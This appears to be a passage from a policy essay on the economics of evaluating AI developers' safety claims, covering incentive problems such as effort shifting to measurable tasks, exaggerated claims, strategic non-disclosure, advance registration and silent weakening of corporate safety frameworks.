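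If the regulator rejects every result that such a mixture could produce, it also rejects an honest developer whose single model has violation rates of 4% and 4%, because the outputs look the same. One solution is a single limit on the average of the two rates, such as 3%. Models A and B both average 4%, so each of them, and any mixture of them, would exceed it. But a developer could then offset a high rate in one category with a low rate in the other. A regulator with deeper access could instead test each model separately.

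### Effort that moves to whatever is easy to measure

Suppose a unit of effort spent on refusal training reduces harm by 10 units, and the evaluator credits 90% of that because the tests are good. The same effort spent on incident reporting would reduce harm by 15 units, but the evaluator credits only 30% of that because the evidence is weak. The developer would get 9 units of credit for refusal training and 4.5 for incident reporting, so it chooses refusal training and reduces harm by 5 units less than it could have.

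The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) summarises their multitask model as showing that someone who works on several tasks puts too much effort into those an employer can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts their example of teachers. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may be better, even though test scores are easy to measure.

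An evaluator who followed this advice would give less credit for refusal training. At 45% credit, both kinds of work would earn 4.5 units, and the developer would no longer have a reason to avoid incident reporting. It would also have only half as much reason to work on safety, though. The advice suits teachers who want to teach creative problem-solving anyway, but a developer under commercial pressure might spend less on safety.

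It is probably better to require some hard-to-measure procedures outright. As with the fraud training, whether to adopt one depends on the best estimate of its benefit, here 15 units. The evaluator can require an incident-reporting procedure and test it with drills without deciding how many units of harm it prevents.

Better measurement would also help. If incident reporting could be measured well enough to earn more than 60% credit, the developer would choose it over refusal training. At 70%, for example, it would be worth 10.5 units to the developer. Individual developers may not want to pay for a better method of measurement that their rivals can use for free, so there is a case for public funding.

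Funders can also subsidise the tests. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a regulator that pays part of a drug company's trial costs, but only if it approves the drug. The company tests in stages and can stop after any of them. In simulations based on antibiotic data, this approach increased the benefit to society by more than 35% over standard trials. That figure combines the effects of the subsidy and the staged testing, so it doesn't show what the subsidy alone would achieve.

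Paying only after approval also avoids attracting developers who know their interventions are useless. Suppose a funder covers half the cost of the £2 million test. If it pays in advance, the developer pays £1 million, and the false-pass rate at which a useless intervention becomes worth submitting falls from 2% to 1%. If the funder pays only after a pass, that rate falls only slightly, to 1.98%. The expected cost for a developer with an 80% chance of passing would still fall from £2 million to £1.2 million.

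A developer working on the task that the evaluator measures may improve only the score. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) separates productive effort from "window dressing", which affects a rating without making the product better. Training a model on material that resembles the test can be window dressing. Giving more credit for well-measured gains makes such training more tempting, so the evaluator needs tests the developer has not seen.

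### A standard that makes the other company do less

Rules can also shift effort between companies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

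A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model developer and a bank each earn £1 million for every unit of safety in the finished assistant. Adding x units costs the company that adds them £0.5x² million. Without regulation, each adds one unit, the assistant reaches a safety level of 2, and each company makes £1.5 million.

Now a regulator requires the bank's finished assistant to reach at least 1.6. If the developer adds nothing, the bank has to supply all 1.6 units. The developer makes £1.6 million, slightly more than before, while the bank makes only £0.32 million. The rule is meant to raise the safety level but lowers it from 2 to 1.6. If the regulator also required the developer to add at least one unit, the level would return to 2.

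This result is theoretical and depends on the bank still finding the product worth selling. But it gives evaluators who judge only finished assistants a reason to ask what the model's developer contributed.

### Claims that grow to offset the discount

If an evaluator halves every claimed gain, developers will learn to double their claims. A developer with a true gain of 30% claims 60% and gets credit for 30%, while an honest rival with the same gain gets 15%. Discounts should therefore depend on the evidence, not the size of the claim. An evaluator who calculates a gain from complete test records can ignore the claim.

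Even a reward based on evidence can encourage exaggeration if it also depends on the claim, as Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the cost of the test by a likelihood ratio that compares how probable the result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if there were no effect. For a result with normally distributed noise of known size σ, a true effect μ and a claimed effect m, the average reward is

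cost × e^(mμ/σ²).

A developer whose intervention has no effect (μ = 0) gets back only its cost, as intended. But any developer whose intervention works earns more on average by exaggerating its effect. If the true effect is as large as the noise, an honest claim earns 2.7 times the cost on average, and a claim three times as large earns 20 times the cost. The exaggerated claim usually earns less than the honest one, but it pays so much after a lucky result that its average is higher.

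If developers can also state how noisy the test is, a useless intervention can become profitable. Suppose an intervention does nothing, but its developer claims an effect as large as the true noise and reports half of the true variance. Random variation would look like strong evidence, and the developer would earn 2.7 times its cost on average. The evaluator should estimate the noise from the data, as in the earlier calculation for prompts that share a template.

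Ramdas constructs rewards that avoid both problems. In one version, the developer states its claim before the test, and the reward depends on how much closer the result is to the claim than to zero. On average, the developer earns most by stating the true effect, however noisy the test is. The proof assumes that developers care only about their average profit and can't tamper with the data.

When evaluators can't see the data, they can compare a developer's past claims with what happened in use, and multiply its new claims by the ratio of real to claimed gain. A developer that always doubles its claims will have a ratio half as high as an honest rival's, so after the first few cases exaggerating no longer helps it. This works only if each developer has its own record. If a regulator applies the industry's average ratio to everyone, a developer still benefits from exaggerating, and its rivals'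 claims are discounted more as a result.

### Published rules and secret tests

An evaluator can publish a discount schedule that states in advance how much credit each kind of evidence will earn. Developers can then work out whether a better test would earn enough extra credit to be worth running, and the evaluator can't invent a discount for a company it dislikes. But a schedule with steps gives developers little reason to do more than the minimum for each step. If credit doubles at 1,000 prompts, few developers will run 1,500. A formula based on the width of the uncertainty interval avoids this, because every improvement in precision earns a little more credit.

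The evaluator can publish the formula and keep the prompts secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied secret tests in a computer simulation of six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and gradually learn what the benchmarks reward. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matches.

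Moving from public benchmarks to private ones shrank the gap for most benchmarks but widened it for a few, depending on which abilities the private questions gave more weight to. A private fraud test made up mostly of phishing emails could therefore mislead the bank if real scammers wanted fake investment websites.

The researchers use the simulation to generate hypotheses for others to test. It is not evidence of how real companies behave, because the researchers chose its rules, including a mismatch between what the benchmarks reward and what customers need, and so partly built the gap into the model.

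### When silence is bad news

A developer with a disappointing result may prefer not to publish it. Suppose developers' true gains are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Every developer has tested its intervention, can publish the result for free and can't lie about it. If buyers assume that silent developers have an average gain of 50%, everyone above 50% publishes. The remaining developers then average 25%, so everyone above 25% publishes too. This continues until buyers assume that any silent developer has a gain close to zero.

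Economists call this process unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom and describes two reasons it can fail.

One reason developers withhold results is that publishing can harm them, for example if attackers learn from the prompts. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of credit. Developers with gains below 20% will stay silent, and buyers will correctly assume that their gains average 10%. A developer with a gain of exactly 20% is indifferent, because publishing would also leave it with 10% credit. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a small harm need not prevent full disclosure. Developers will stay silent only if the harm is large enough that some would rather have buyers assume the worst about them than publish.

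Unravelling also fails if buyers don't know whether a developer has any results. If half of the developers in the example never ran a test, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look like one of them. Buyers would then assume a gain of about 41% for any silent developer, and every developer with a lower result would stay silent.

Even if buyers know that a developer runs tests, they may not know how many. A developer that publishes three good results may have run three tests or thirty. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails in several models where the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that it has disclosed all of it.

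A pass/fail decision gives developers another way to withhold information, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains. Suppose gains are again spread evenly, and a bank buys any assistant with an expected gain of at least 60%. If every developer with a gain above 20% proves only that it exceeds 20%, their average gain is 60% and the bank buys from all of them. Those with gains above 60% have no reason to be more precise, because they make the sale anyway. If the bank gave more credit for larger gains, the best developers would publish their exact figures, and the bank would no longer judge the others by an average that includes them.

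Advance registration makes it easier to interpret a developer's failure to report a result. The developer files a description of each test before running it, including the source of the prompts, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. The evaluator can then ask for every registered result and give no credit if one is missing. Developers could still try a test privately and register it only if they expect to pass, so registration works best if the evaluator holds the prompts.

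Registration can be too demanding if it rules out cheaper evidence. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model researchers who can manipulate their findings. Requiring registered experiments instead of observational studies would prevent the manipulation, but they find that when experiments are expensive, it is better to accept some manipulated results than to lose too much research. For AI, this suggests requiring registration for cheap prompt tests but accepting some unregistered evidence when the alternative is a costly trial with real users.

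### What studies of AI developers have found

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build AI safety benchmarks, most of them in industry, for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

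Li and colleagues recruited the five through professional networks and social media, so their views may not be typical. But if other companies work the same way, buyers can assume that an established developer has internal results, and should ask for them instead of benchmark scores. A refusal would count only slightly against the developer, since it may have good reasons to keep users' conversations private.

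Developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous, provide more systematic evidence about silence. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For every material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

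Under a strict standard, 64% of the changes were silent, with a 95% interval from 59% to 69%. Under a lenient standard, which counts a change as disclosed if the account names the commitment or its general type, 30% were silent. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

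The difference may not be deliberate. Zhu considers whether the people who write the summaries don't know about every change, but that alone would not explain why weaker commitments go unmentioned more often. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no other person independently checked the work. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and most of his corrections made the companies look slightly more open.

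Zhu proposes making companies list every change. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without mentioning that it dropped a particular test. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2, so readers can find each change themselves. An evaluator who credits a developer's procedures could require the same, and withdraw the credit if a commitment disappears without notice.

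But withdrawing credit after every failure would give developers a new reason to hide failures. Suppose a developer discovers that its filter has stopped working, and reporting the fault would lose it credit worth £20 million. If outsiders would find out only 30% of the time, hiding the fault costs £6 million on average. The evaluator could penalise concealment, but the penalty would have to exceed about £47 million to make reporting cheaper. An easier solution is to let developers keep most of their credit if they report promptly and fix the fault, so that reporting costs them less than £6 million.
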